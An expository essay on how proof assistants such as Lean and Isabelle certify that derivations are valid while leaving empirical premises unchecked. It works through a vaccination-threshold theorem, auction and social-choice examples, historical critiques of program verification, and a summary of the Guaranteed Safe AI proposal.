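# Machine-checked derivations with untrusted premises: formal proof in physics, economics and policy models

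## How a proof assistant separates an argument's derivation from its premises

A proof assistant is a computer program in which people write definitions, statements and proofs in a formal language, and which checks every step of a proof. Examples are Lean, Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Agda. Mathematicians have used proof assistants to check proofs of the four-colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture about the packing of spheres. Writing an argument in such a language is called formalisation, and it is now also done outside mathematics. *The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) lists formalised work in optics, special relativity, thermodynamics and quantum information, along with early efforts in economics, finance, chemistry and biology.

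Arguments in physics, economics and policy start from claims about the world, unlike a theorem about prime numbers. A physicist assumes a force law, an economist assumes that bidders try to maximise their gains, and an epidemiologist assumes a measured rate of contagion. Anything an argument assumes is a premise, and the chain of steps from the premises to the conclusion is the derivation. An argument is valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not they are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. The argument "All metals sink in water; lithium is a metal; therefore lithium sinks in water" is valid but unsound, because lithium floats and the first premise is therefore false.

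A proof assistant can certify that an argument is valid, but it cannot check empirical claims, such as those about lithium. Krippendorf and colleagues distinguish three questions: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement faithfully expresses the intended argument, and whether the assumptions are appropriate for the system under study. The software checks only the first.

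### Why the author of a proof does not matter

In Lean every object has a type, and the notation `m : ℝ` declares that m is a real number. Propositions are types too, and a proof of a proposition is an object of that type. A proof of "P implies Q" is a function that turns any proof of P into a proof of Q. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an expression has the stated type, which a fairly simple program can do.

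Krippendorf and colleagues illustrate this with kinetic energy. They describe a particle by a mass, a velocity and a proof that the mass is positive, define its kinetic energy as ½mv², and prove that this is never negative. The proof takes three commands. The first replaces the name "kinetic energy" with its formula, the second retrieves the fact that the mass is positive, and the third combines that with the fact that the square of the velocity is never negative. These commands, called tactics, build a complete proof object, which goes to the kernel.

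The kernel is the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects a finished proof. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a book on Lean's inner workings, describes it as the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions of Lean's logic and check them. The tactics, the editor and any AI system that suggested the proof are all outside the kernel. If an error in any of these produces a faulty proof, the kernel rejects it. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), gave a simple example in *Lean*, a talk that May. He showed a "proof" that 3 is odd which offers 2 as the number k for which 3 = 2k + 1, and Lean rejects it at once. He said that nobody needs to trust him or his automation, only the kernel.

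So it doesn't matter who wrote the derivation. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents formalised a hundred-page proof from quantum complexity theory, writing all 126,367 lines of Lean in the final library. Lean's kernel checked the proof, so nobody has to vouch for the agents' reasoning. To check what had been proved, one of the researchers behind the original theorem audited the top-level statements and, with the team, went through the definitions beneath them, down to Lean's primitives.

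Lean's developers are stricter still about unreviewed AI-generated proofs, which their reference manual classes as possibly malicious, meaning that the code may be constructed to mislead. For high-risk cases, they recommend that someone write the theorem's statement in a separate, trusted file. A tool called comparator then builds the submitted proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel, an independent checker, or both, and confirms that the proved statement matches the one in the trusted file.

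Even then, a reader must trust that Lean's logic is consistent, that comparator and its sandbox work, that no bug affects all the checkers at once, and that the statement in the trusted file means what the reader thinks it means. These assumptions form the trusted base, which is everything a reader must still believe in order to believe a checked conclusion. They are enough for a theorem of pure mathematics, but a reader who wants to act on the conclusion of a policy argument must also believe its premises.

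### A vaccination target as a checked theorem

Suppose a health ministry wants to know what share of the population it must vaccinate for an infection to decline. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of people whom one case infects when everybody else is susceptible. Write v for the share of people vaccinated and e for the vaccine's efficacy, the proportion of vaccinated people whom it protects. A fraction ev of the population is then immune, and of the R0 people to whom a case would have passed the infection, only the fraction 1 − ev can still catch it. Each case leads to R0(1 − ev) new ones, and infections fall if that number is below 1. The rest is algebra:

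- R0(1 − ev) < 1
- 1 − ev < 1/R0, dividing by R0, which is positive
- ev > 1 − 1/R0, rearranging
- v > (1 − 1/R0)/e, dividing by e, which is also positive.

Fine, Eames and Heymann (2011), in *Herd Immunity*, trace the threshold for a perfect vaccine, 1 − 1/R0, to papers by Smith in 1970 and Dietz in 1975, and give the version with e as the standard correction for an imperfect one. The formula is still used, for example in *Determining Herd Immunity Thresholds for Hepatitis A Virus Transmission*, which applies it to people who inject drugs in 16 US states, with efficacy set at 95%.

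In Lean the argument looks roughly like this:

```
def effectiveR (R0 e v : ℝ) : ℝ := R0 * (1 - e * v)

theorem coverage_threshold (R0 e v : ℝ)
    (hR : 0 < R0) (he : 0 < e) :
    effectiveR R0 e v < 1 ↔ (1 - 1 / R0) / e < v := by
  ...
```

The first line defines `effectiveR` as a formula in three real numbers. The theorem that follows uses the same three numbers, which may take any real values. The two items in brackets, `hR` and `he`, are hypotheses, which are premises written into the statement of the theorem. `hR` is the premise that R0 is positive, and `he` is the premise that e is positive. Anyone who applies the theorem to particular numbers must first supply proofs of both. The conclusion comes after the colon, and the double arrow in it means "if and only if". The dots stand for the proof, which is the algebra above in a form that Lean can check.

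The theorem holds for any R0 and e above zero, so one check covers every case the ministry might care about. With R0 = 3 and e = 1, the threshold is 67%. *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) gave that figure for COVID-19. If the efficacy is 0.8, the threshold rises to 83%. If R0 is 5 and the efficacy is still 0.8, the formula gives exactly 1, and v would have to exceed 100%. Vaccinating the whole country would leave 5 × 0.2 = 1 new infection per case, so the epidemic would hold level and not shrink. Two officials could accept the same certificate and still disagree about whether a campaign is feasible, solely because they assume different values of R0 and e, which the kernel does not check.

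### Four places where a premise can sit

The hypotheses are the easiest premises to find because they appear in the theorem's statement. The two in `coverage_threshold` are harmless, but those in other theorems may not be. Jin (2026), in *A Lean 4 Verification Report for Completing the Arakawa–Moreau Conjecture*, describes a checked proof in algebra that takes as hypotheses several earlier published theorems and the link between the formal objects and the ones in the paper. Jin acknowledges this openly and claims only a checked deduction from those hypotheses.

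Extra hypotheses can also enter a formalisation unnoticed. Lu and colleagues found that when a lemma needed a construction, their agents sometimes assumed that it existed instead of building it. The lemma's proof then compiled, but the construction was still missing. On 29 April 2026 their project contained a single explicit gap, yet 114 of its 283 target declarations were not fully formalised. In the worst case, the hypotheses cannot all be true at once, so the theorem is vacuously true and applies to no case.

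An axiom is a statement declared true without proof, and every theorem built on it depends on it, even though the theorem's statement doesn't mention it. Lean's *Axioms*, a chapter of the reference manual, gives an example in which a false axiom leads Lean to accept a proof that 2 = 5. Lean cannot check whether a new axiom is consistent with the rest. The ministry could have declared "the population mixes evenly" as an axiom, but Krippendorf and colleagues advise against adding physical assumptions this way, because incompatible axioms can compromise later results. Stating the assumption as a hypothesis instead makes the theorem explicitly conditional on it.

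A proof can use an axiom without showing it, so proof assistants offer an axiom audit, a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on, directly or through other theorems. In Lean the command is `#print axioms`, and for `coverage_threshold` it should return `[propext, Classical.choice, Quot.sound]`, the three standard axioms behind ordinary mathematics in Lean. Roughly, they state that equivalent propositions are equal, that one can pick an element from any collection known to be nonempty, and that related objects become equal when one groups them together. If the proof, or any result it uses, contained a step the author had left unproved, the list would also include `sorryAx`.

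That report is useful, but it leaves out everything about vaccines, because hypotheses and definitions are not axioms. Jin's proof also has a clean audit, and Jin warns that the command does not certify the truth of the outside theorems the proof relies on. Some newer tools go further. *KAPPA* (2026), a system for checking the proofs in statistics papers, also reports which hypotheses a proof uses, because a hypothesis can remain in a statement after the step that needed it has been removed. This leaves less to read, but somebody still has to decide whether the used hypotheses are true.

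Definitions are harder to check, because the kernel accepts any that are well-formed. In the vaccination theorem, the definition of `effectiveR` contains nearly all the epidemiology. If the author had left e out of both that definition and the conclusion, the theorem would still have passed, with a target of 67% at R0 = 3 however effective the vaccine was. Lu and colleagues had a similar problem with a source paper that equates an operator, given as a sum over the edges of a graph, with a matrix expression. An early draft defined the operator as that expression, which made the equation true by definition.

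Krippendorf and colleagues write that definitions "must simply be trusted", and that anyone who relies on a formalisation has to check them. *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean* (Tooby-Smith, 2026) makes this easier by labelling the starting points of a particle-physics argument "Input" and everything derived from them "Res.". The inputs include the two Higgs fields, the formula for their potential energy and the condition that makes the potential stable. All of these enter as definitions, so an axiom audit would list none of the physics.

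The last place is outside the file, in how people read the conclusion. Nothing in `coverage_threshold` refers to infection, and "infections fall" is an English gloss on `effectiveR R0 e v < 1`. Nothing limits v to a share of the population either, so v = 1.2 is allowed, and "no coverage suffices" depends on the reader knowing that coverage stops at 100%. A worse mistake is easy to make with e. Fine and colleagues define it as protection against transmission, but a trial may well report protection against disease. A vaccine that prevented disease but neither infection nor infectiousness would give the unvaccinated no protection.

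One can move part of the interpretation back into the proof. *Certified Qualitative Analysis of the SIR ODE and Reusable Scalar Lemmas* (Hulak, Ramos and de Queiroz, 2026) uses Isabelle to formalise the classical epidemic model, which sorts people into susceptible (S), infectious (I) and recovered. In that model the number of infectious people changes at the rate I(βS − γ), where β governs transmission and γ recovery. While anyone is infectious, that number therefore grows exactly when βS/γ is above 1. If vaccination has removed a fraction ev of a population of size N from the susceptible group, S equals (1 − ev)N at the start. With R0 = βN/γ, the ratio is then R0(1 − ev), which is the quantity in the ministry's definition.

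The earlier gloss is now a derived result, but it adds the premises that the population is closed and that new infections are proportional to the product of S and I. The name `R_zero` could also mislead readers. The Isabelle files use it for βS/γ at the starting moment, and Hulak and colleagues caution that this equals the basic reproduction number only if everyone is susceptible at the start. In a population that is already half immune, with a true R0 of 3, `R_zero` would be 1.5. Someone who used that value as R0 in the threshold formula would get a target of 33% instead of 67%.

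### What the vaccination theorem leaves to be believed

Put together, the premises behind the ministry's number are roughly these:

- *Even mixing.* Everyone is equally likely to infect everyone else. Vegvari and colleagues cite a simple COVID-19 model in which differences in age and social contact bring the threshold down to 43%, almost a third below the figure for even mixing, and another study that puts it as low as 20% in some populations.
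- *Vaccination at random.* Fine and colleagues imagine a high-risk group in which each case infects five others and a low-risk group in which each case infects one. The formula demands 80% of everybody, yet vaccinating 80% of the high-risk group alone could in theory prevent outbreaks. Clusters of unvaccinated people push the other way, since outbreaks can start in them even when average coverage is high.
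- *Uniform protection.* The same e holds for every group, and immunity does not wane.
- *A fixed R0.* Vegvari and colleagues stress that R0 depends on demography and behaviour as well as on the pathogen. Early estimates for the COVID-19 virus in different countries ran from 2.0 to 6.5. At an efficacy of 0.8 the formula turns that range into targets from 63% to 106%.

Epidemiologists already know this. Fine and colleagues wrote that "models are just tautologies of their assumptions", and they advised managers of vaccination programmes to be wary of target thresholds and in most circumstances to aim for 100% coverage. A proof assistant certifies that a model's conclusions follow from its assumptions. In the ministry's case, that meant checking four lines of algebra that nobody doubted, but a derivation can also run to a hundred pages, or come from an AI system faster than any expert can read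 it. Does the certificate then leave a reader with less to judge, or does it move the same difficulty elsewhere?

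## The case that a checked derivation leaves people less to judge

Economists, physicists and AI researchers have all argued that a checked derivation leaves a reader with less to judge. Kerber, Lange and Rowat made the case for proof assistants to economists in *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016). Tooby-Smith made a case to physicists in *A Perspective on Interactive Theorem Provers in Physics* (2025), and Krippendorf and colleagues, including Tooby-Smith, made a more guarded one in October 2026. The case consists of several separate arguments, and a reader can accept some without the others.

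### A short statement can stand in for a long proof

Thomas Hales's proof of the Kepler conjecture was 120 pages long, not counting the computer code. As Kerber and colleagues recount, twelve referees worked on it for five years and ended up "99% certain" that it was correct. Hales then started a project to formalise the proof, which finished in August 2014 after about 20 person-years of work. The theorem can be stated in one sentence: no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the face-centred cubic one, which is how greengrocers stack oranges. A reader who trusts the proof assistant has to check that the formal statement expresses that sentence, but doesn't have to check the proof as the referees did, because the assistant's kernel checks each step.

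Fermat's Last Theorem is a more extreme case. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is above 2. Anthropic released a formal proof of it in September 2026. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, and Krippendorf and colleagues think a person would struggle to review it.

The saving is smaller when a statement depends on specialised definitions. Kerber and colleagues formalised Vickrey's theorem about second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The theorem says that bidding exactly what the item is worth to you is weakly dominant, meaning that no other bid does better, whatever the others do. The Isabelle statement is a few lines long and assumes that there is more than one bidder, that valuations are not negative and that the auction is a second-price auction. But a careful reader also has to check the definitions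 of "second-price auction" and "weakly dominant", which are in other files. The six files total 404 lines, while the usual proof on paper is one paragraph. An economist would probably finish the paper proof sooner. The argument from length therefore works best for long proofs about simple objects, but arguments in economics and physics are often about complicated ones.

### The proof assistant makes no silent assumptions

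Kerber and colleagues also tell economists that a computer is never tired or intimidated by authority and "does not make hidden assumptions". Their example comes from matching theory, which studies problems such as assigning doctors to hospitals. In 2005 Hatfield and Milgrom published a paper that others came to regard as one of the field's most important advances in two decades. Eight years later Aygün and Sönmez showed that many of its results fail without an assumption the paper did not state. The omission came from an ambiguity about what the model takes as given, and Kerber and colleagues think a proof assistant would probably have exposed it. That seems right, although Aygün and Sönmez found it by reading.

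Formalisation exposed a gap in a proof of Arrow's impossibility theorem. According to the theorem, no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking can meet three mild-looking conditions, one of which is that nobody is a dictator. Tobias Nipkow tried to formalise two short proofs by John Geanakoplos but got stuck on one because its central lemma left out material in two places. He wrote to Geanakoplos, who dealt with both points in the published version. The missing material was part of the derivation, though, rather than a premise about voters.

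Physicists may have more to gain. Their papers tend to mix definitions, assumptions and approximations, and Krippendorf and colleagues point out that anyone who formalises an approximation has to say what is being approximated and under what conditions. That could mean stating the order of the error and the inequalities that define where the approximation holds. Physicists don't usually do this, but formalisation would require them to.

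However, Lean only requires authors to state the assumptions that the proof needs. It would have accepted the vaccination theorem without a stated assumption of even mixing, because that assumption is already built into the formula that defines `effectiveR`.

### Experts can judge premises without following the algebra

*Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (Caminati, Kerber and colleagues, 2013) explicitly divides the work between an Isabelle user and the auction designer. In the auction, people bid on bundles of goods, and each winner pays what their winning costs the other bidders. The Isabelle user writes down the definition of the auction and the properties it should have, and the designer reviews both. The main property is that every valid set of bids leads to exactly one outcome. The Isabelle user then writes the proofs and Isabelle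 checks them, so the designer never has to read them.

Caminati and colleagues also made the designer's share of the checking easier. To run the auction, a computer needs an algorithm for finding the winners, and such algorithms are hard to review. A designer would just define the winning bids as those with the highest total value. The team wrote both the algorithm and this plain definition, and proved in Isabelle that they agree. The designer reads the definition, and Isabelle generates the software from the algorithm. If the definition is right and Isabelle and its code generator work, the software is right too.

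One of their worked examples shows what the designer still has to decide. Bidder 1 offers 2 for a pair of items, while bidders 2 and 3 each offer 2 for either item. Giving one item each to bidders 2 and 3 produces the highest total value, 4. The other bidders get items worth 2 in total whether or not bidder 2 takes part. Bidder 2 takes nothing from them and so pays nothing, and the same goes for bidder 3. The seller therefore gives away both items, even though bidder 1 offered 2 for them. The proof of a unique outcome covers this case, but only the designer can say whether the result is acceptable.

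Caminati and colleagues report that leading auction theorists had no doubts about the important theorems in their field, but worried that the theory might not cover complicated auctions or bidders who dislike risk. This supports the idea that experts should spend their time on the premises. It also suggests that auction theorists already spent little time worrying about derivations.

A shared library spreads the work of judging definitions over many papers. Tooby-Smith argued in a 2025 perspective for PhysLean, an open-source library of formalised physics that is now part of Physlib. Once reviewers have examined a definition, later authors can build on it, which Krippendorf and colleagues call trust by authority. Each use that turns out as expected is also some evidence that the definition is right, which they call trust by reuse.

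They also worry that if AI systems write all the proofs, fewer people will develop the judgement that the division of labour relies on, because people learn to choose good definitions partly by struggling with proofs. Krippendorf and colleagues write that full trust is possible only for someone who can understand the full proof, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the physicist can skip it.

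### A changed premise reveals what depended on it

Kerber and colleagues mention only in passing that a computer can easily rerun a proof, but this could be one of the larger benefits for arguments with disputed premises. If someone deletes the premise that efficacy is positive from `coverage_threshold` and runs Lean again, the step that divides by e fails. In a large project, every proof that relied on the deleted premise stops working and the others still pass, whereas a referee with a paper proof would have to trace the connections by hand. When a proof fails this way, its conclusion might still be true for another reason.

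Douglas (2026), in *Axioms for physical reasoning*, builds a method for theoretical physics around this kind of tracking. He names each physical postulate so that readers can see which ones any later result uses. He tries the method on the Seiberg–Witten solution, a result in quantum field theory that physicists trust although nobody can yet prove it rigorously.

Christian Geist and Ulle Endriss varied the premises systematically, in work that Kerber and colleagues describe. They studied how to extend a person's ranking of single options to a ranking of sets of options, where a set can be thought of as a promise of one of its members, without saying which. Economists had proposed nearly 50 conditions that such a ranking might satisfy. Geist and Endriss encoded 20 of them and used a SAT solver, a program that looks for a way to make a list of yes-or-no conditions all true. From about a million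 combinations, covering cases with up to eight options, they obtained 84 theorems, each showing that certain conditions cannot all hold together. One condition appeared in every theorem, and others appeared in none.

One of their results concerned a published theorem from 2000 that rested on four of these conditions. Each looks reasonable. With four options, a being the best and d the worst, they lead to the following:

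- A certain middling option beats a gamble between a better and a worse one, so {b} beats {a, c}. Adding the same option to two sets cannot reverse a preference, so {b, d} is at least as good as {a, c, d}.
- A chance of something better improves a set, so {c, d} beats {d}. Adding a to both, {a, c, d} is at least as good as {a, d}.
- Replacing the better option in a pair with a worse one makes the pair worse, so {a, d} beats {b, d}.

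So {a, c, d} is at least as good as {a, d}, which is better than {b, d}, which is at least as good as {a, c, d}. That would make {a, c, d} better than itself, so no ranking meets all four conditions, and any theorem that assumes them is vacuous. Ritxar Arlegi had shown in 2003 that the particular ranking the theorem described breaks one of the conditions, and the solver showed that no other ranking satisfies all four. Of these arguments, this one gives the best evidence that a machine can also help judge premises, though only by checking whether they are consistent. Here the check relied on small finite cases and a separate proof that the results carry over to larger ones.

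### The author does not have to be reliable

The kernel checks every proof the same way, whoever wrote it. This matters more now that an AI system can produce in minutes a derivation that takes an expert days to check. Krippendorf and colleagues hold that once an AI-written proof of a faithful statement has passed the kernel and an axiom audit, the main work left is to make it readable.

How much this helps depends on which mistakes AI systems make. Douglas thinks their characteristic error in physics is a "hallucinated assumption", an unphysical premise that the system presents as if it had derived it. Algebra errors worry him less, because software can catch them. Formalisation helps with invented premises too, because the system must either prove the claim or assume it somewhere in the file, but a reader still has to check the file for such assumptions. Krippendorf and colleagues warn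 that when code compiles, people become overconfident and forget to ask whether the theorems mean what was intended.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

The most ambitious version of the case concerns AI safety. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers of safety-critical AI should have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee, because testing can miss serious failures. The guarantee has three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect the world, a specification describes which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The certificate may be a formal proof or a bound on the probability of failure.

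One of their examples is an AI system that screens orders for synthetic DNA. The specification requires the system to reject sequences that could help someone make a pathogen or toxin and to accept useful ones. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. For each sequence, the system would have to verify that the risk of harmful use is below a set bound.

People would judge the specification and the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues want society to settle the acceptable level of risk, ideally by collective deliberation, and in one of the stronger versions of the scheme human experts audit the whole world model. Nobody would have to understand the AI system or the proof, because a program of a few hundred lines can check a proof, though finding one may be very hard. That program is the only part of the verifier that people would need to understand. Dalrymple and colleagues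 expect this to help regulators, who could challenge a developer's stated assumptions, and rival states, which could check each other's certificates without trusting each other. They compare this with the verification that made some nuclear treaties possible.

They acknowledge that the part left to people is hard. "Harm" has no agreed formal definition, and an easier measure used in its place may stop tracking harm once a capable system optimises for it. A model of human behaviour that is both accurate and understandable may not be possible, so they suggest specifying a range of things a person might do and proving safety for all of them. They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit.

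They also give a simple formula for how errors in a world model weaken a guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a system provably meets its specification in the model for n steps. Then it should meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, that bound is 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. So a correct proof can still give a weak guarantee, and somebody has to estimate ε without help from the verifier.

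The British government has funded similar work through its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which employed Dalrymple when the proposal appeared. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) puts the backing for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme at £59 million. In April 2025 nine teams were starting work on methods for giving AI systems quantitative guarantees in areas such as infrastructure and healthcare. One Oxford project planned to analyse AI that automates business processes, using probabilistic models of those processes. Another, SAGEflex, concerned AI agents that coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the British power grid, where operators had not adopted such agents because they lacked safety guarantees. The project was to produce safety specifications, a set of test problems and a software platform.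 Both projects have much narrower aims than preventing harm in general, and engineers could plausibly write an adequate world model for each.

### Fewer judgements, or the same ones made visible

These arguments support two claims. The weak claim is that people face the same judgements about premises as before, but can now see them. The strong claim is that the judgements become fewer and easier.

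Douglas holds the strong claim. He accepts that the physicist must still justify the assumptions, but says this task becomes "a finite, inspectable one rather than a diffuse act of faith". Dalrymple and colleagues also hold the strong claim, since they expect regulators and the public to be able to assess specifications but not the AI system itself. They add that AI could make people's part of the work even easier by proposing specifications and finding cases where two of them conflict. However, their reply about the complexity of the world depends only on the weak claim.

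Krippendorf and colleagues hold the weak claim about premises, since they leave it to science to assess the exposed assumptions, but they think physicists will have less checking to do overall because the machine takes over the derivation. In the abstract of his 2025 perspective, Tooby-Smith goes further and describes proof assistants as guaranteeing the correctness of definitions as well as theorems. In a paper a year later, he and his co-authors take the more defensible view that readers must check definitions for themselves. Kerber and colleagues' offer to economists is also closer to the weak claim, since exposing a hidden assumption may not make it any easier to assess.

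The difference matters most where premises are hard to assess and derivations are easy. Krippendorf and colleagues argue that formalisation could do harm in fields such as history, because it would make arguments look more trustworthy without making them so.

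## The case that the difficulty moves into the premises

Critics worked out most of the opposing case between 1979 and 1994, before Lean existed, in debates about program verification and the testing of computer models of nature. Program verification means proving that a program meets its specification, a formal description of what the program should do. In both debates, the critics asked how much people could learn about the world from such checks.

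### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, denied that program verification could work at all. Their main argument goes roughly like this:

- Mathematicians come to believe a theorem because other people read its proof, retell it, generalise it and use it elsewhere.
- The formal verification of a working program is too long and too dull for anyone to read, let alone retell.
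- So a verification gives nobody good reason to be confident in the program.

They had good evidence about how mathematicians behave. Kempe's proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Heawood found a fatal flaw. American and Japanese topologists reached contradictory results about the same object and exchanged proofs, but neither group could find the other's mistake. A third group then produced a proof that supported the Americans. But a proof assistant could not have accepted both of the original proofs, which suggests what a machine could add.

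The argument's weak point is its assumption that somebody has to read the proof. De Millo and colleagues considered an automatic verifier, but said that belief in it would be blind faith and predicted that for any real program its message would always be "NOT VERIFIED". Lean's kernel has since accepted the huge library that Lu and colleagues' agents wrote, and people can inspect a kernel, so faith in it need not be blind. McCarthy (1985) also replied that people can finish debugging a proof, whereas no feasible number of successful test runs settles whether a program is correct, except in a few unimportant cases. Donaldson (2010) granted verification's successes over thirty years, but thought it a "massive leap" to conclude that they rebut De Millo and colleagues' paper.

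The argument still applies to definitions and theorem statements, which people do have to read. Krippendorf and colleagues' "trust by reuse" is a social process of the kind De Millo and colleagues described.

De Millo and colleagues also raised a "fundamental logical objection" that is closer to the question of premises. Users' requirements are informal and a program is formal, so someone has to translate one into the other, and no proof covers that step. They added that a program and its specification are often not independent. When the two disagree, programmers change one in light of the other until they match, which makes the match weaker evidence than it looks. The same problem arises when an author adjusts a Lean definition until the proof goes through.

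That November, the magazine that published the paper printed readers' letters as *Comments on Social Processes and Proofs* (1979). W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification, largely accepted the logical objection but thought it was out of date. He wrote that verifiers already distinguished proving that a program satisfies its specification from asking whether the specification is what the users wanted, which cannot be proved. In his experience, mistakes in specifications usually outnumbered mistakes in programs. A verified program might still send out a cheque for $0.00 because its specification didn't rule that out. He still thought verification was worth doing, since the program has to satisfy its specification as well as the specification being what the users wanted.

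Another correspondent, Richard Hill, cited a survey of 69 data-processing organisations, which spent on average 48% of their staff hours maintaining and enhancing programs. Of that time, 40% went on enhancements for users and only 17% on emergency fixes and routine debugging. Hill concluded that people needed ways to avoid wrong specifications much more urgently than ways to prove programs correct. The survey doesn't quite show this, because users may ask for new features even when the original specification was good. De Millo and colleagues replied that there was no objective evidence that verification worked even as well as ad hoc testing.

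The paper still divides readers. Lipton (2019) recounts in *A Polemical Overreach?* that an editor who was reprinting it as a classic heard from a colleague that it overreached. In *Fetzer*, a message to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2019) found the paper's account of how mathematical proofs differ from verifications "pretty accurate".

### A correct program with the wrong model

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning station at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large contingent of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The station had detected its own radar signals reflected from the rising moon. In *The Limits of Correctness*, Smith (1985) wrote that the alarm would probably still have happened if somebody had proved the system's program correct.

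Programmers write both a program and its specification in terms of a model of the world, and a model has to leave things out to be useful. A correctness proof compares the program with the specification, so it doesn't test the model against the world. But the computer acts in the world, where the things left out can matter, so a provably correct program can still do the wrong thing. Smith wanted computer scientists to say "relative consistency" instead of "correctness". He pointed out that logicians have a precise theory of how descriptions relate to a model, but nobody has one of how a model relates to the world.

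He also showed how a specification can fail even when it depends on almost no facts about the world. Suppose you want a program that factors a number C, and you specify that it must return A and B such that A × B = C. You prove that your program does this, give it 14, and get 1 and 14. So you add that neither A nor B may be 1. A program that returns −1 and −14 would meet the new specification too.

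The factoring mistake is much easier to find than the failure to account for the moon at Thule. It shows up the first time someone runs the program, and adding another condition fixes it. A simulated attack would not have exposed the Thule problem unless whoever wrote the simulation had thought of the moon. Smith made this point about simulations in general. They are also built on models, so they test whether the program fits the model without testing whether the model fits the world. Ladkin (1996), in *Limiting Program Verification*, a response to Smith, agreed that such failures deserve concern and noted that the causes of computer failures range from human carelessness to subtle problems that only experience revealed.

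Smith thought that trying to prove a program correct was useful because it forces people to spell out their model and exposes many simple bugs. He also stressed that people reason with partial models just as computers do, so he was as uneasy about a person deciding within seconds to launch missiles as about a machine doing so. His argument is a good reason not to treat a certificate as a guarantee about the world, but it is not a reason to prefer an unchecked derivation, which relies on a model just as much.

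### Proofs about programs and the machines that run them

The philosopher James Fetzer went further than Smith, arguing in *Program Verification* (1988) that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is impossible even in theory. He reasoned that deduction can establish what follows from the definition of an algorithm, which is a logical structure. But a program causes a physical machine to behave in certain ways, and people can learn how physical things behave only from experience. His main target was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that one can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it.

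In *Editorial Process Verification*, ten researchers (Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and colleagues, 1989) called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" and blamed the editors for publishing it. They said that Fetzer had attacked a straw man, since he cited no one who claimed to offer an absolute guarantee, and that many technical papers carefully described the limits of verification. They also said that he had overlooked a large body of work on verifying compilers, operating systems and hardware, and that his argument would count equally against most of theoretical computer science.

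In a reply published alongside the letter, Fetzer insisted that Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had claimed certainty, though he conceded that one of his own sentences, about assembly-language programs, might be "literally false". He denied having called verification useless and said his point was that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee performance. He argued that because compilers and hardware are physical things, any verification of them has to draw on experience and cannot be conclusive. The editor-in-chief, Peter Denning, stood by the decision to publish Fetzer's article and said it had gone through four reviewers and four rounds of revision.

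Despite the insults, the two sides agreed on a good deal. Three years before Fetzer's article, *Program Verification* (Boyer and Moore, 1985) quoted a conditional claim made for a system that checks FORTRAN programs. The claim was that if the machine's FORTRAN processor meets the published standard, its arithmetic is accurate enough, and the input satisfies the stated condition, then the program will finish without run-time errors and its results will satisfy the output condition. Fetzer's argument works against an unconditional guarantee, but not against this claim, because it takes the machine's behaviour as a premise.

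Ladkin gives a short refutation of the claim that program verification is impossible. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and if the specification is a statement that is always true, one step of logic proves that the program satisfies it. This refutes the literal claim, but only by using a specification that requires nothing of the program. Anyone who wants a more useful specification for a real machine has to assume something about the machine.

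Fetzer's point also applies to epidemics and markets, because they are physical or social systems. An epidemiologist who uses `effectiveR` still has to look for evidence that infections follow the formula.

### Why agreement with the data does not prove a model

Looking for evidence also has limits. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, Validation, and Confirmation of Numerical Models in the Earth Sciences*, concluded that nobody can verify or validate a numerical model of a natural system. By verification they meant showing that a model is true, which is much more than showing that a program meets its specification.

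Oreskes and colleagues argue that natural systems are never closed, so something outside the model can always affect the result. They also argue that model results are non-unique, meaning that different models can produce the same output. Concluding that a model is right because its prediction came true is the fallacy of affirming the consequent, since the predicted event may have happened for another reason. According to Oreskes and colleagues, agreement with observation partially confirms a model, and people can judge models only relative to one another.

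The vaccination formula shows how much this can matter. Suppose half the population has been vaccinated and the ministry observes that each case leads to 1.5 new ones. At least three pairs of values fit that observation exactly:

| Assumed R0 | Assumed efficacy | New infections per case at 50% coverage | Coverage that must be exceeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 67% |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 75% |
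| 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 100% |

`coverage_threshold` is correct for every row, but in the last row no campaign can succeed. A second observation, at 80% coverage, would distinguish the three rows, which predict 0.6, 0.9 and 1.2 new infections per case at that level. But a model with uneven mixing might fit both observations and imply yet another target.

One can object that Oreskes and colleagues set too strict a standard. If validating a model means showing that it is true, no model of nature passes, including those that engineers rely on every day. Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, found that ecologists often contradicted one another about validation, with some calling it essential and others impossible. They disagreed partly about what the word means. A modeller can test whether a model is accurate enough for a stated use, which is usually what matters for a policy argument. But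 the test has to resemble the use, and a ministry that wants to know what happens at 90% coverage may only have data from 50%.

### The same objections to guarantees for AI

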